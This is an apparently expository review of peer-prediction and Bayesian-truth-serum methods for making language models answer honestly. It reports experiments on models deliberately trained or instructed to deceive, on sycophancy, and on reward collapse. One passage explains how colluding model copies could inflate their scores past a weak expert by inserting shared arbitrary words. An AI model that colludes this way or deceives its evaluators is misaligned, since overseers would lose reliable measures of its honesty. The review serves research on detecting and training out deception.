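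An evaluator who can't solve the puzzle can also ask people to predict what a randomly chosen person would say. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that most people say 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. If Alice correctly predicts Bob's answer and he fails to predict hers, the evaluator has a reason to trust Alice. The surprisingly popular method relies on the same asymmetry.

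This comparison assumes that Alice and Bob are honest. Rewarding them for predicting each other and for being hard to predict wouldn't make them honest, because they could predict honestly and answer the puzzle at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore dropped the prediction question and added a third person, Carol, who reads Alice's answer and predicts Bob's. Alice earns more if her answer helps Carol. But this change loses some of what made the puzzle work, because an answer of "4" helps Carol predict "3" only if she can tell from it, or from the working Alice shows, what other people are likely to get wrong.

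### Sources, targets and experts

In the full method, language models play all three parts. Alice is the source, Bob is the target and Carol is the expert. All the participants answer the same question, and each takes a turn as source and as target with every other participant. For every pair, each expert calculates the probability of the target's answer with and without the source's answer in view. A source s then earns

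Σ [log P(target's answer | answer of s) − log P(target's answer)],

where the sum runs over targets and experts. An expert earns the sum of the two log probabilities instead of their difference. This is a logarithmic scoring rule applied to both forecasts, so it gives the expert a reason to forecast honestly.

The experiments by Qiu and colleagues did not use the experts' rewards. Their prompt describes Alice and Bob as students who answer independently. It gives the expert three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with only Alice's answer. The program then calculates the probability that the expert would produce Bob's exact text. Answers were usually 300 to 1,000 words long and consisted mostly of reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final answer does.

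Their first theorem assumes that participants and experts share a prior over everyone's honest answers. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher average score. As in earlier methods, the average score is a mutual information, which misreporting can't increase. The theorem also states that no other equilibrium gives experts a higher average score, but the proof covers only participants. Experts would score highest if every participant always gave the same answer, because those answers would be the easiest to predict.

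The second theorem lets priors differ. It uses a slightly different score, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms, and it assumes that participants and experts draw their priors independently from the same population. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can then expect to gain more than ε by lying, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

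16(I + L)/ε · log[(I + L)/ε + |A|/δ].

Here |A| is the number of possible answers, I limits how much one participant's answer can change the log probability of another's, and L limits how much two priors can differ in the log probability of the same answer. If I and L are both 1, these probabilities can change or differ by a factor of at most about 2.7. With an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the formula then requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts for a question with four options, and about 1.6 million of each for free text of up to 1,023 characters.

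Smaller groups may work in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient size, not a minimum. But the experiments used only a handful of models, and the experts were often far smaller than the participants, so it is hard to treat experts and participants as samples from one population. Whether the method works on such groups therefore has to be judged from the experiments.

### Retraining a deceptive model

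The experiments used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, science, law and general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions to require free-form answers, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards.

For the training test, they took Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size), and made it deceptive by training it on 50,000 false but convincing answers. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with a single expert of only 135 million parameters. They then built 120,000 pairs from the best-scoring and worst-scoring answers and trained the deceptive model to prefer the better-scoring answer in each pair.

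This training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It also worked better than training on a judge model's direct ratings of the answers, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

That is a striking result for such a small expert, but the set-up was favourable. Three of the four copies were honest, so the score only had to pick out the odd one. The pairs were also fixed before training began, so the model could not try new answers and learn which ones the expert overrates, as it could if training continued with fresh scores. Qiu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the method withstands optimization pressure, but a single round of training on fixed pairs applies little pressure.

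### Whether weaker experts work better

In another test, versions of Llama-3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the questions, and Mistral, with 7 billion, acted as the expert. The larger versions tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues then compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, at sizes of 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, using experts with 135 million to 7 billion. The scores separated honest copies from deceptive ones best when the expert was much smaller than the participants. Direct judging worked worst when the judge was much smaller, and did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

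They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who has to predict a defendant's answer after hearing from an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony greatly improves the prediction and deceptive testimony makes it much worse, which widens the gap between the honest and deceptive informants' scores.

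The effect appeared with models instructed to lie and also with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. It also appeared when the participants came from several model families, whose honest answers should resemble one another less.

The evidence on whether scores track correctness is less encouraging. Qiu and colleagues measured how closely answers' scores correlated with their correctness for participant models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

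| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation for the peer prediction score | Correlation for the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are always fairly low, but that can't explain a negative one. The juror explanation can't either, because if a strong expert relied less on the source, the correlation should shrink towards zero. An answer that contains a typical mistake may help a capable expert predict small, error-prone participants more than a correct answer does. Someone who has a 7-billion-parameter model and trusts it would do better here to ask it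 for a rating, since that judge outperforms every expert in the table.

An expert's size doesn't reliably predict whether it will catch deception, either. The next table shows how often the honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy, where guessing would give 50%.

| Expert | Copies of Mistral, 7 billion | Copies of Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Copies of Qwen2.5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 53% | 67% | 65% |
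| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 70% | 44% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| SmolLM, 360 million | 72% | 79% | 80% |

The three smallest experts all did well, but one of the two largest did almost as well, and the worst was mid-sized. These figures support a narrower claim, that a weak expert can be good enough. Qiu and colleagues advise trying several experts on a few questions with known answers and keeping the best one, so in practice the method needs some ground truth.

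The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. When Qiu and colleagues averaged both by subject, it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Each of these figures rests on only part of a data set of 255 averages, so the exact values mean little. But the correlation was also much higher for science and technical subjects overall (0.66) than for the rest (0.33). Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors disagree less in technical subjects. Another possible reason is that a correct derivation helps an expert follow another correct derivation, while one model's knowledge of an isolated fact is weak evidence of whether another model knows it. On a general-knowledge question, a popular misconception may predict other models' answers better than the correct answer does.

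### When most of the models deceive

The theorems cover the case where one participant lies and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when several lie by running groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B in which one, two or three were told to deceive.

| Deceptive copies out of four | Mistral as expert, 7 billion | SmolLM as expert, 360 million |
|---|---|---|
| One | Honest copies score higher | Honest copies score higher |
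| Two | Deceptive copies score higher | Honest copies score higher |
| Three | Deceptive copies score higher | Mixed results |

With Mistral as the expert, the method rewarded deception once half the group was deceptive. Neither side had a majority, so group sizes alone can't explain the result. With the smaller expert, a copy that switched from honesty to deception lowered its own score on average, whatever the others did. Incentives depend on this comparison, but a developer who ranks models by score could still pick a deceptive one if most of the group is deceptive.

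These copies had the same instructions, but no plan to help one another. Models that did coordinate could gain far more, and a weak expert might make it easier for them. Suppose two copies of a model each add the same ten arbitrary words to an answer, chosen by a rule the expert can't infer. The expert might give each word in the target's answer a probability of 0.001 without the source's answer in its prompt, and 0.5 with it. The ten words would then add 62 to the source's score without improving the answer. A fixed catchphrase wouldn't work as well, because both of the expert's prompts include some of the target's earlier answers, so it would predict the catchphrase anyway.

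Copies of one model could arrive at such a rule without exchanging messages, since they would all reason in the same way. Qiu and colleagues propose making collusion harder by using a large and diverse group, perhaps including people. This is also meant to help with another weakness, which is that a participant who knows something nobody else knows has no reason to report it, because it doesn't help to predict anyone. In the slides, they describe their remedies for both problems as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

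### Models that grade another model's answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, avoid free text by asking models for a verdict. One model, the generator, answers a question, and three others, the discriminators, each label the answer correct or incorrect. The determinant mechanism scores the discriminators' labels against one another over batches of eight questions. Each discriminator then shifts its probabilities towards the labels that scored higher, and the process repeats ten times. The generator gets a reward when its answer agrees with the majority's verdict. None of this changes the models' parameters, so the updates for a whole data set take less than 20 seconds.

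All the models had about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions they got right on two sets of school science questions (ARC), a broad test of knowledge (MMLU) and a set of very hard science questions (GPQA).

| Test | Best discriminator before the game | Best majority vote by another method | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
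| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The game beat the best alternative vote by 9 percentage points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on MMLU. Part of that gain came from raising weak discriminators to the level of the strongest, which had already done better than the other votes on three of the four tests. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the final result was still below the 25% that guessing would give.

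Chen and colleagues prove that the discriminators settle on truthful labels, assuming that each one starts close to a truthful strategy and stays there. Without that assumption, discriminators that swapped "correct" and "incorrect" would score just as well. The proof also requires the discriminators' errors to be independent given the right answer. That is doubtful, because two of the three discriminators come from the same model family, and one of those two is the same model as the generator. In one case from the paper, the generator gave a mouse running from a coyote as an example of learned behaviour. All three discriminators accepted this at first, and two still did after the game.

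Internal Coherence Maximization, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) credits to Wen and colleagues (2025), is a related method that compares a single model's answers to different questions. As that paper describes it, the method searches for the set of answers in which the model assigns each answer the highest probability given all the others. The objective has no term for how predictable an answer was to begin with, so labelling every claim "true" could score well, much as visitors who always say "high" do under output agreement.

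### Tests with newer models

The models in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues all date from 2024 or earlier. Participants in the direct tests of deception had at most 27 billion parameters, and the retrained model had 8 billion. The 405-billion-parameter model appeared only in the comparison of model sizes.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried similar scores with stronger models on a different task. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, they compared ways of scoring a review, summary or answer against a reference text. They checked whether the score rose after changes that added no information, such as rephrasing the text, padding it or stating its opinions more forcefully, and whether it fell after they removed information.

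One of the scores was the difference in log probability. Two others built on *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025), in which a model judges whether two texts describe the same item. A text's score rises if the model links it to the matching reference and falls if the model links it to an unrelated one, so the score again measures agreement beyond chance. In their new version, Xu and colleagues break the references into single claims and ask whether the text supports each one.

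| Score | Raised by an empty change, out of 30 tests | Failed to fall when information was lost, out of 37 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
| Difference in log probability | 7 | 5 |
| Same item or not, whole texts | 0 | 15 |
| Support for single claims | 0 | 3 |

A score can pass the first kind of test by being too noisy to react to anything, which probably explains some of the success of the version for whole texts. The version for single claims is more convincing because it also detected most losses of information. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to fool when it rated texts directly, but not when it answered the narrower questions behind these two scores. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the form of the question.

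On all four data sets that had human ratings, the best judge's scores still correlated with those ratings more closely than any peer-based score did. The gap was narrowest on one set of peer-grading reviews (0.54 against 0.46) and widest on summaries (0.48 against 0.21). A judge is the better choice for a developer who only wants to know which of several ordinary texts people would prefer. The peer-based scores are more useful when whoever wrote the text has a reason to inflate its rating.

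None of the texts came from a model trying to deceive the scorer, and Xu and colleagues chose all the changes in advance. A model trained on one of these scores may find changes that nobody thought of. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) already uses a signal inspired by peer prediction to train models on reasoning problems without using the correct answers, so a score's resistance to changes found during training matters more than its resistance to any fixed list of changes.

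## Training a language model with the Bayesian truth serum

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to favour. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, even when the user gave no reason for it. Training on human ratings can make this worse, because people often rate an agreeable answer above a correct one. Mytsyk and colleagues tried to remove this tendency by training with BTS scores. They sampled many responses from one model and treated those as the respondents, so they didn't need a crowd.

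### One round of training

The main experiments used SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 1,000 true-or-false questions. Each question comes with a statement in which the user contradicts the right answer. For example, the user says that Yangon is the capital of Myanmar, and the question is whether the capital is Naypyidaw. The right answer is "true".

The program samples 64 responses to the same prompt. Each contains some reasoning, an answer of "true" or "false", and a prediction of the percentage of people who will say "true". The program computes each response's BTS score within the group, weighting the information score and the prediction score equally. It then updates the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the standard deviation,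 and makes responses that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. The reward never uses the correct answer, although whoever wrote the users' statements had to know it.

Suppose there are only four responses to the question about Naypyidaw.

| Answer | Predicted share of "true" | Information score | Prediction score | Total | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
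| True | 60% | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| True | 80% | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| True | 50% | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| False | 30% | −0.49 | −0.43 | −0.92 | −1.73 |

Three quarters of the group answer "true", and the geometric mean of the predictions for it is 52%, so "true" scores log(0.75 / 0.52), or 0.37. The response that followed the user does worse on both scores, and the update makes it less likely.

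If the predictions stay the same but three responses follow the user and only one says "true", each "false" gets an information score of 0.61 and the only correct answer gets −0.73. The score therefore discourages sycophancy only if the predictions account for how often responses follow the user.

### What the theorems establish

Mytsyk and colleagues treat the 64 responses as independent respondents with a common prior. Each response's signal is a random draw from the model's own honest belief about the question. The common prior is easier to defend here than in a survey, because all the responses come from the same model and prompt. The theory also requires stochastic relevance. It models sycophancy as a mixture in which each response gives the user's answer with some fixed probability, regardless of its signal, and otherwise reports the signal.

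Under these assumptions, the best prediction is still the honest one, which now accounts for the responses that follow the user. According to a second theorem, following the user in a large group scores lower on average than answering honestly, whether the rest of the group is honest or any fixed fraction of it is sycophantic.

The restaurant example shows why. Suppose half the visitors say "high" whatever they ate, and everyone's predictions allow for it. A disappointed visitor expects an information score of 0.14 for saying "low" and −0.08 for saying "high". Everyone expected the automatic praise, so it doesn't make "high" surprisingly common. Under the 2005 method, a bloc of 22% was enough to make her lie. If the visitors instead predict as though everybody were honest, she expects −0.55 for "low" and 0.15 for "high", so lying scores better.

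The last theorem carries over the earlier result about whole groups. In a large group, no shared rule, such as always agreeing with the user, gets a higher information score than honesty, but swapping the answers gets the same score. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that a model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to end up swapping, because any mixture of honesty and swapping scores lower than either one alone.

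These results don't prove that training reduces sycophancy. The theorems compare expected rewards while everyone's strategy stays fixed, but GRPO changes the strategies. The results about answers also require a very large group, and nobody knows whether a group of 64 is large enough. They also hold only on average over questions, so a single question can reward sycophancy. In one example, each signal barely changes a response's prediction, and 90% of the honest answers already match the user's view. Always agreeing with the user then earns 0.59, and answering honestly earns 0.37. If only 10% match the user's view, agreeing earns −1.61. Honesty here means reporting the model's belief, so if that belief is wrong, the reward preserves the error.

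Mytsyk and colleagues expect the predictions to become accurate first and the answers to improve afterwards. Sycophancy rose at first in four of the five runs that used BTS scores, as it should if they are right. But they ran each version only once, so the rise could be noise, and they didn't compare the predictions with the group's actual answers.

### When every response agrees

When all 64 responses agree and predict unanimous agreement, BTS gives each a score of zero, so GRPO has no differences in score to learn from and the model doesn't change.

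Once a group of responses is unanimous, rewarding agreement has the same effect under GRPO as the Bayesian truth serum, even though it gives the group the maximum reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so giving every response 1 teaches the model no more than giving every response 0. Rewarding agreement can still lead a model to wrong answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives a model towards whichever answer was already its most common, right or wrong. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained to match its own majority vote worked out the right answers to two science problems and then gave "0" as its final answer to both.

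BTS can also push a group towards unanimity. In one training group, the user pressed the stereotype that people from Cape Verde are lazy. Of the 64 responses, 62 rejected it, one accepted it and one was unreadable. Two of the rejections predicted that 57% and 60% of people would accept the stereotype. If the others predicted about the same, each rejection had an information score of about 0.86 and the acceptance had a score of about −3.6. The majority was right this time, but the scores would have been the same if it had been wrong.

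One run collapsed after Mytsyk and colleagues removed the prediction score. The model was no longer penalized for inaccurate predictions, so nothing kept its predictions consistent with its answers. Early in its second pass through the training questions, it began giving the same answer to every validation question. Its answers never changed under pressure, but its accuracy was about 50%, because half the correct answers are "true". The program still selected this version as the best because it ranks versions by how rarely they change their answers.

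The full score doesn't reliably prevent this collapse. Phi-3-mini, another small model, also collapsed while training on it. Mytsyk and colleagues chose an earlier version by hand after looking at its accuracy, so the Phi-3-mini result depended on correct answers. They suggest that a future selection rule could detect a collapse without correct answers by checking how much the model's answers vary from question to question.

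### Results on five models

Mytsyk and colleagues asked each model 100 new questions, each with and without the user's statement. A question counts as a flip if the model's two answers differ. These prompts didn't ask for a prediction.

| Model | Flips before and after training | Accuracy with the user's statement | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 23% → 4% | 80% → 93% | 97% → 95% |
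| Phi-3-mini | 22% → 13% | 75% → 92% | 91% → 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% → 33% | 63% → 78% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% → 12% | 90% → 91% | 98% → 95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% → 19% | 84% → 86% | 88% → 87% |

Only SmolLM3 had a statistically significant fall in flips after correction for the number of tests. Qwen3 had little room to improve, but Llama and Gemma had plenty.

In another test, the user pushed back over five turns of conversation. All five models went longer on average before first changing their answer, and the increase was significant for three of them. But a model that always gave the same answer would do well on two of the test's three parts. The remaining part placed the right option at random, and no model went significantly longer on that part before changing its answer.

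Some of the flips may not be sycophancy. In one example, the user claims that prenatal vitamins cause birth defects and asks whether pregnant people should take them. Before training, SmolLM3 reasoned that the claim was false and then wrongly answered "false", apparently judging the claim instead of the question. All three responses that Mytsyk and colleagues print for a question about the capital of Mongolia make the same mistake. This mistake causes flips only when the correct answer is "true", so comparing the two halves of the test would show how common it is, but they don't report that comparison.

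The users in this test are also always wrong, so a model could score well by learning to ignore or contradict them. But a user's opinion can be evidence, and *BASIL* (2025) proposes measures that separate sycophancy from reasonable changes of mind. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes a similar problem with another training method. That method makes models follow hints less but doesn't teach them which hints to trust.

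### Comparing rewards and methods

The next table compares rewards for SmolLM3, using prompts that don't ask for a prediction. Before training, the flip rate was 22% or 23% and accuracy with the user's statement was 78% to 80%.

| Reward | Flips after training | Accuracy with the user's statement |
|---|---|---|
| BTS, equal weights | 4% | 93% |
| BTS, prediction score counts double | 2% | 94% |
| BTS, information score counts double | 9% | 90% |
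| Prediction score only | 9% | 89% |
| Information score only | 47% | 49% |
| Matching the correct answer | 5% | 95% |
| Peer truth serum | 7% | 93% |
| Robust BTS | 33% | 66% |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total payment | 22% | 74% |

BTS did about as well as a reward for matching the correct answer. But ordinary training on the same 800 questions with their correct answers did slightly better, with 1% flips and 99% accuracy, and used about one eightieth of the computing power. BTS uses more computing power because the model has to write 64 responses to every question. Mytsyk and colleagues didn't try smaller groups.

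Two other methods also use correct answers. Pinpoint tuning changes only the parts of the model most responsible for sycophancy. It cost about as little as ordinary training and reduced flips to 3%, but accuracy under pressure fell from 73% to 61% when the prompt also asked for a prediction. SMART, which searches for good lines of reasoning and then trains on them, left flips at 17%. Someone who has a few hundred reliable answers should therefore use them for ordinary training.

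When such answers aren't available, consistency training is a natural alternative, but Mytsyk and colleagues didn't test it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the model first answers a question that omits the user's opinion, and is then trained to give the same response when the opinion is included. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) presents a newer form. Both methods take the desired answer from the model itself, as BTS does, but without comparing 64 responses. If consistency training works as well as BTS on these questions, there is little reason to use BTS for this purpose.

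### Whether the theory explains the improvement

The success of the prediction score alone is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which honest and sycophantic responses earn the same expected prediction score. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested explanations. One is that the prompt also tells the model it will earn more for an answer that is more common than expected, which may affect its behaviour even when the reward ignores the answer. The other is that responses giving the majority's answer may also make better predictions.

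The vitamin example supports the second explanation. Before training, SmolLM3 predicted that 90% of people would say "true" when it was given only the question, and 10% when it was also given the user's claim. If 80% of a group answered "true", the first prediction would score −0.04 and the second −1.36. A reward for prediction alone would then discourage the reasoning that also led to the wrong answer. The change in its prediction conflicts with the assumption that sycophancy affects only the answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* also conflicts with that assumption, and Mytsyk and colleagues cite it as evidence that sycophancy changes a model's internal representations too.

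Robust BTS failed here despite its guarantee for small groups, while the peer truth serum worked although its guarantees are weaker. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that rewards have to be higher for rarer answers, as they are in BTS and the peer truth serum. They add that robust BTS may simply have been too noisy.

The formulas support the second possibility. Suppose a response predicts that 80% of the group will say "true", and robust BTS uses that prediction to score another response. If 90% say "true", that answer earns 0.08 more than "false" on average. If only 70% do, "false" earns 0.08 more. Robust BTS therefore also favours answers that are more common than predicted. But each score depends on a single peer's answer, and in this example a response that says "true" earns either 1 or 0, so chance easily hides a difference of 0.08.

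The peer truth serum also uses a single peer, but it can separate the answers much more clearly. In this experiment, it kept a record of answer frequencies for each question, which started at 50% for each answer and changed only after a group had been scored. During the first pass through the questions, it therefore gave the same reward for a match on either answer, which is output agreement. In a group where 90% say "true", that answer then scores 0.80 more than "false" on average. Flips on the validation questions fell at every check, from 22% early in the first pass to 7% early in the second. Extra reward for rare answers can't explain the part of this fall that came during the first pass.

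A simpler explanation is that most of the model's responses were already right on most questions, so any reward that clearly favoured the majority would have helped. Training with plain output agreement would test this, but Mytsyk and colleagues left that for later work. Rewarding the majority answer would still reinforce mistakes on questions where the majority is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace correct answers in training, and whether the errors on different questions have a common component. If they don't, the errors may largely cancel out.

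Another problem is that the prompt asks what percentage of people on Earth will say "true", but the program scores the prediction against the model's own responses. One question is whether to tilt your head back during a nosebleed, and the correct answer is "false". Suppose 90% of the responses say "false", while the model correctly predicts that 60% of people would say "true". At first the mismatch helps, because "false" is much more common among the responses than predicted, which gives it an information score of 0.81. But the accurate prediction about people scores −0.55, while a prediction of 10% would score zero. Continued training therefore trains the model to predict its own responses when the prompt asks about people.

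## The surprisingly popular method applied to language models

A developer could apply the surprisingly popular (SP) method to language models by asking several of them to answer a question and predict one another's answers, which costs far less than surveying people. The method will help only if a minority of the models, or of samples from one model, gives the right answer when the majority is wrong.

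Some crowds of language models include models that answer correctly when the majority is wrong. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84% of them and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So on about one question in seven, the majority was wrong but some model had picked the right answer, no doubt sometimes by luck. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models and found that their errors lean towards options with more Wikipedia page views. Models are therefore drawn to some wrong answers, much as people are drawn to Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. But the SP method also needs models to predict one another's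 mistakes.

### Comparing an answer's probability with and without the question

Goel (2023) made an early attempt with one model and no votes in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*. The paper divides the model's probability of giving an answer after the question by its probability of giving the same answer after only a question mark. The second probability replaces the predicted share of votes.

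One question is which fruit Adam and Eve ate according to the Bible, which doesn't specify one. Suppose a model gives "an apple" a probability of 0.20 after the question and 0.002 without it, a ratio of 100. If "the Bible doesn't say" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0001, its ratio is 500, so the method selects it even though it is the less likely answer.

Goel tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions, with the possible answers supplied. The largest gain was 24 percentage points, from 34% to 58%, for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. However, the 34% came from picking the most probable answer, which favours short answers because every extra word lowers the probability. Correcting for length alone raised accuracy to 54%. Across the three LLaMA-2 models, the ratio added only 4 to 7 points beyond that correction. For the older GPT-2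 models, correcting for length hardly helped, and the ratio raised accuracy by 9 to 16 points.

TruthfulQA also overstates the benefit of any method that steers away from a model's most probable answer, because its creators wrote the questions expecting models to fail. Goel therefore tried the ratio on two ordinary tests of common sense, where it usually helped a little and almost never hurt. The ratio did badly where the right answer was "I have no comment", because that answer fits any question, so asking a particular question does little to raise its probability. On the misinformation questions, which often have that answer, the same LLaMA-2 model's score fell from 75% to 8%.

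Since then, researchers have tried asking models to predict one another's answers, calculating the predictions from answers to other questions, and using known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each model.

### Asking models to predict one another

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested the SP method on five open models from three families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They drew 25 answers to each question from each model. In separate prompts, they asked each model what percentage of language models would say yes and how confident it was in its own answer. They compared five rules: majority voting, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the SP method.

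All the questions had two possible answers. BoolQ tests factual knowledge, Com2Sense tests common sense, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions, and Predict-the-Future covers events after the models' training cutoff. The table shows the range of accuracy across models.

| Questions | Single answer, on average | Majority of 25 answers | SP method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 from Humanity's Last Exam | 10–28% | 9–29% | 8–29% |
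| 100 from BoolQ | 61–80% | 61–80% | 60–82% |
| 100 from Predict-the-Future | 49–53% | 45–54% | 48–52% |
| 100 from Com2Sense | 52–76% | 28–77% | 33–75% |

No rule consistently beat asking a model once, and none did best on every benchmark when the rules pooled all 125 answers. The ICML 2026 version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, also concludes that polling models usually doesn't make answers more truthful. An appendix to the first version mentions large SP gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but the results for individual models don't show them. One model gained five points over its majority vote, or about two questions, and the other four gained nothing.

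On Com2Sense, one model's answers were right 65% of the time, but its majority vote was right only 41% of the time. Both figures can be correct only if the votes were fairly close on most questions, yet the majority answer changed in only 1.5% of cases when the researchers varied the sampling randomness. A scoring error seems more likely, so these figures are weak evidence either way.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the answer that the SP method rejected was right 80% of the time. The choice of questions can explain this. The exam's creators kept only questions that leading models had got wrong, so on yes-or-no items almost any rule that follows the models scores badly and its reverse scores well. Reversing the plain majority vote of any one of the five models would have scored between 71% and 91%. A developer can't use such a rule without already knowing that the models are usually wrong.

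### Why the SP method often repeats the majority vote

On the factual questions, the SP method came within about two points of each model's majority vote. This is what happens if models simply expect others to agree with them. Suppose every respondent predicts that 80% will give the same answer as its own. If 70% say "yes", the average prediction for "yes" is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. In general, if a share v says "yes" and everyone expects a share c to agree with them, the actual share exceeds the prediction by

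(1 − c)(2v − 1).

This is positive whenever "yes" has a majority. The method can overrule a majority only if predictions depend on the question as well as on the respondent's own answer.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models' predictions of vote shares closely followed the actual shares, while their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. They conclude that models predict consensus better than they recognise truth. That is a useful warning about treating predicted popularity as evidence. But in a crowd that mostly agrees, a model can predict the vote well by assuming the others will answer as it does. The SP method requires models with the right answer to foresee that others will miss it, which is harder. The paper suggests using predicted agreement to flag questions that need a search, a tool or a human check.

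The paper attributes the failure of all five rules to correlated errors. When a model's most common answer to a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, was wrong, 65% to 87% of its wrong responses gave that same answer. On 53% of the MATH problems that several models got wrong, the models converged on one wrong answer. Correlated errors undermine majority voting, which relies on mistakes cancelling out, but they don't by themselves defeat the SP method, which Prelec and colleagues designed for questions where most people make the same mistake. The SP method fails if everyone makes that mistake, or if the predictions underestimate how common it is.

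The same researchers also measured agreement when there was no correct answer, by showing models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. For some pairs, agreement beyond chance reached 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If two such models used the four letters equally often, they would make the same choice 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They may have reacted to the same feature of the string, such as a letter it contained, which takes little effort to notice, like the colour of the restaurant's sign. The experiment shows that models can agree without shared knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much of their agreement on real questions arises this way.

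Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. One pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

### Calculating predictions from answers to other questions

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) reports more encouraging results from a different approach. The method uses models' answers to many questions to calculate how often one model gives an answer when another does, rather than asking the models for predictions.

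With predictions of this kind, the SP method did worse than majority voting. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on questions with two answers, the SP method was right 80% of the time and majority voting 85%. The reason is easier to see in a smaller example, where two models are always right and two guess at random. If both guessing models choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. Because the reliable models always agree, each one's answer raises the predicted chance that the other gives the same answer. The right answer is therefore predicted to get 2.33 votes but gets only two, so the SP method picks the wrong one.

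Their inverse SP method uses the predictions each model would have made if it had given the other answer. The expected vote for the right answer is then only 1.67, so it wins with two votes. In the simulation, this method was right 90% of the time. It differs from the reversed rule on Humanity's Last Exam, which reversed the final choice rather than the predictions.

The original SP method was unlikely to work in this setting because the predictions are averages over many questions with the options in random order. Such averages can show how often two models agree in general, but not that a particular wrong answer is tempting, as when many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The main theorem also assumes that models err independently given the right answer, though Ai and colleagues extend their results beyond that assumption.

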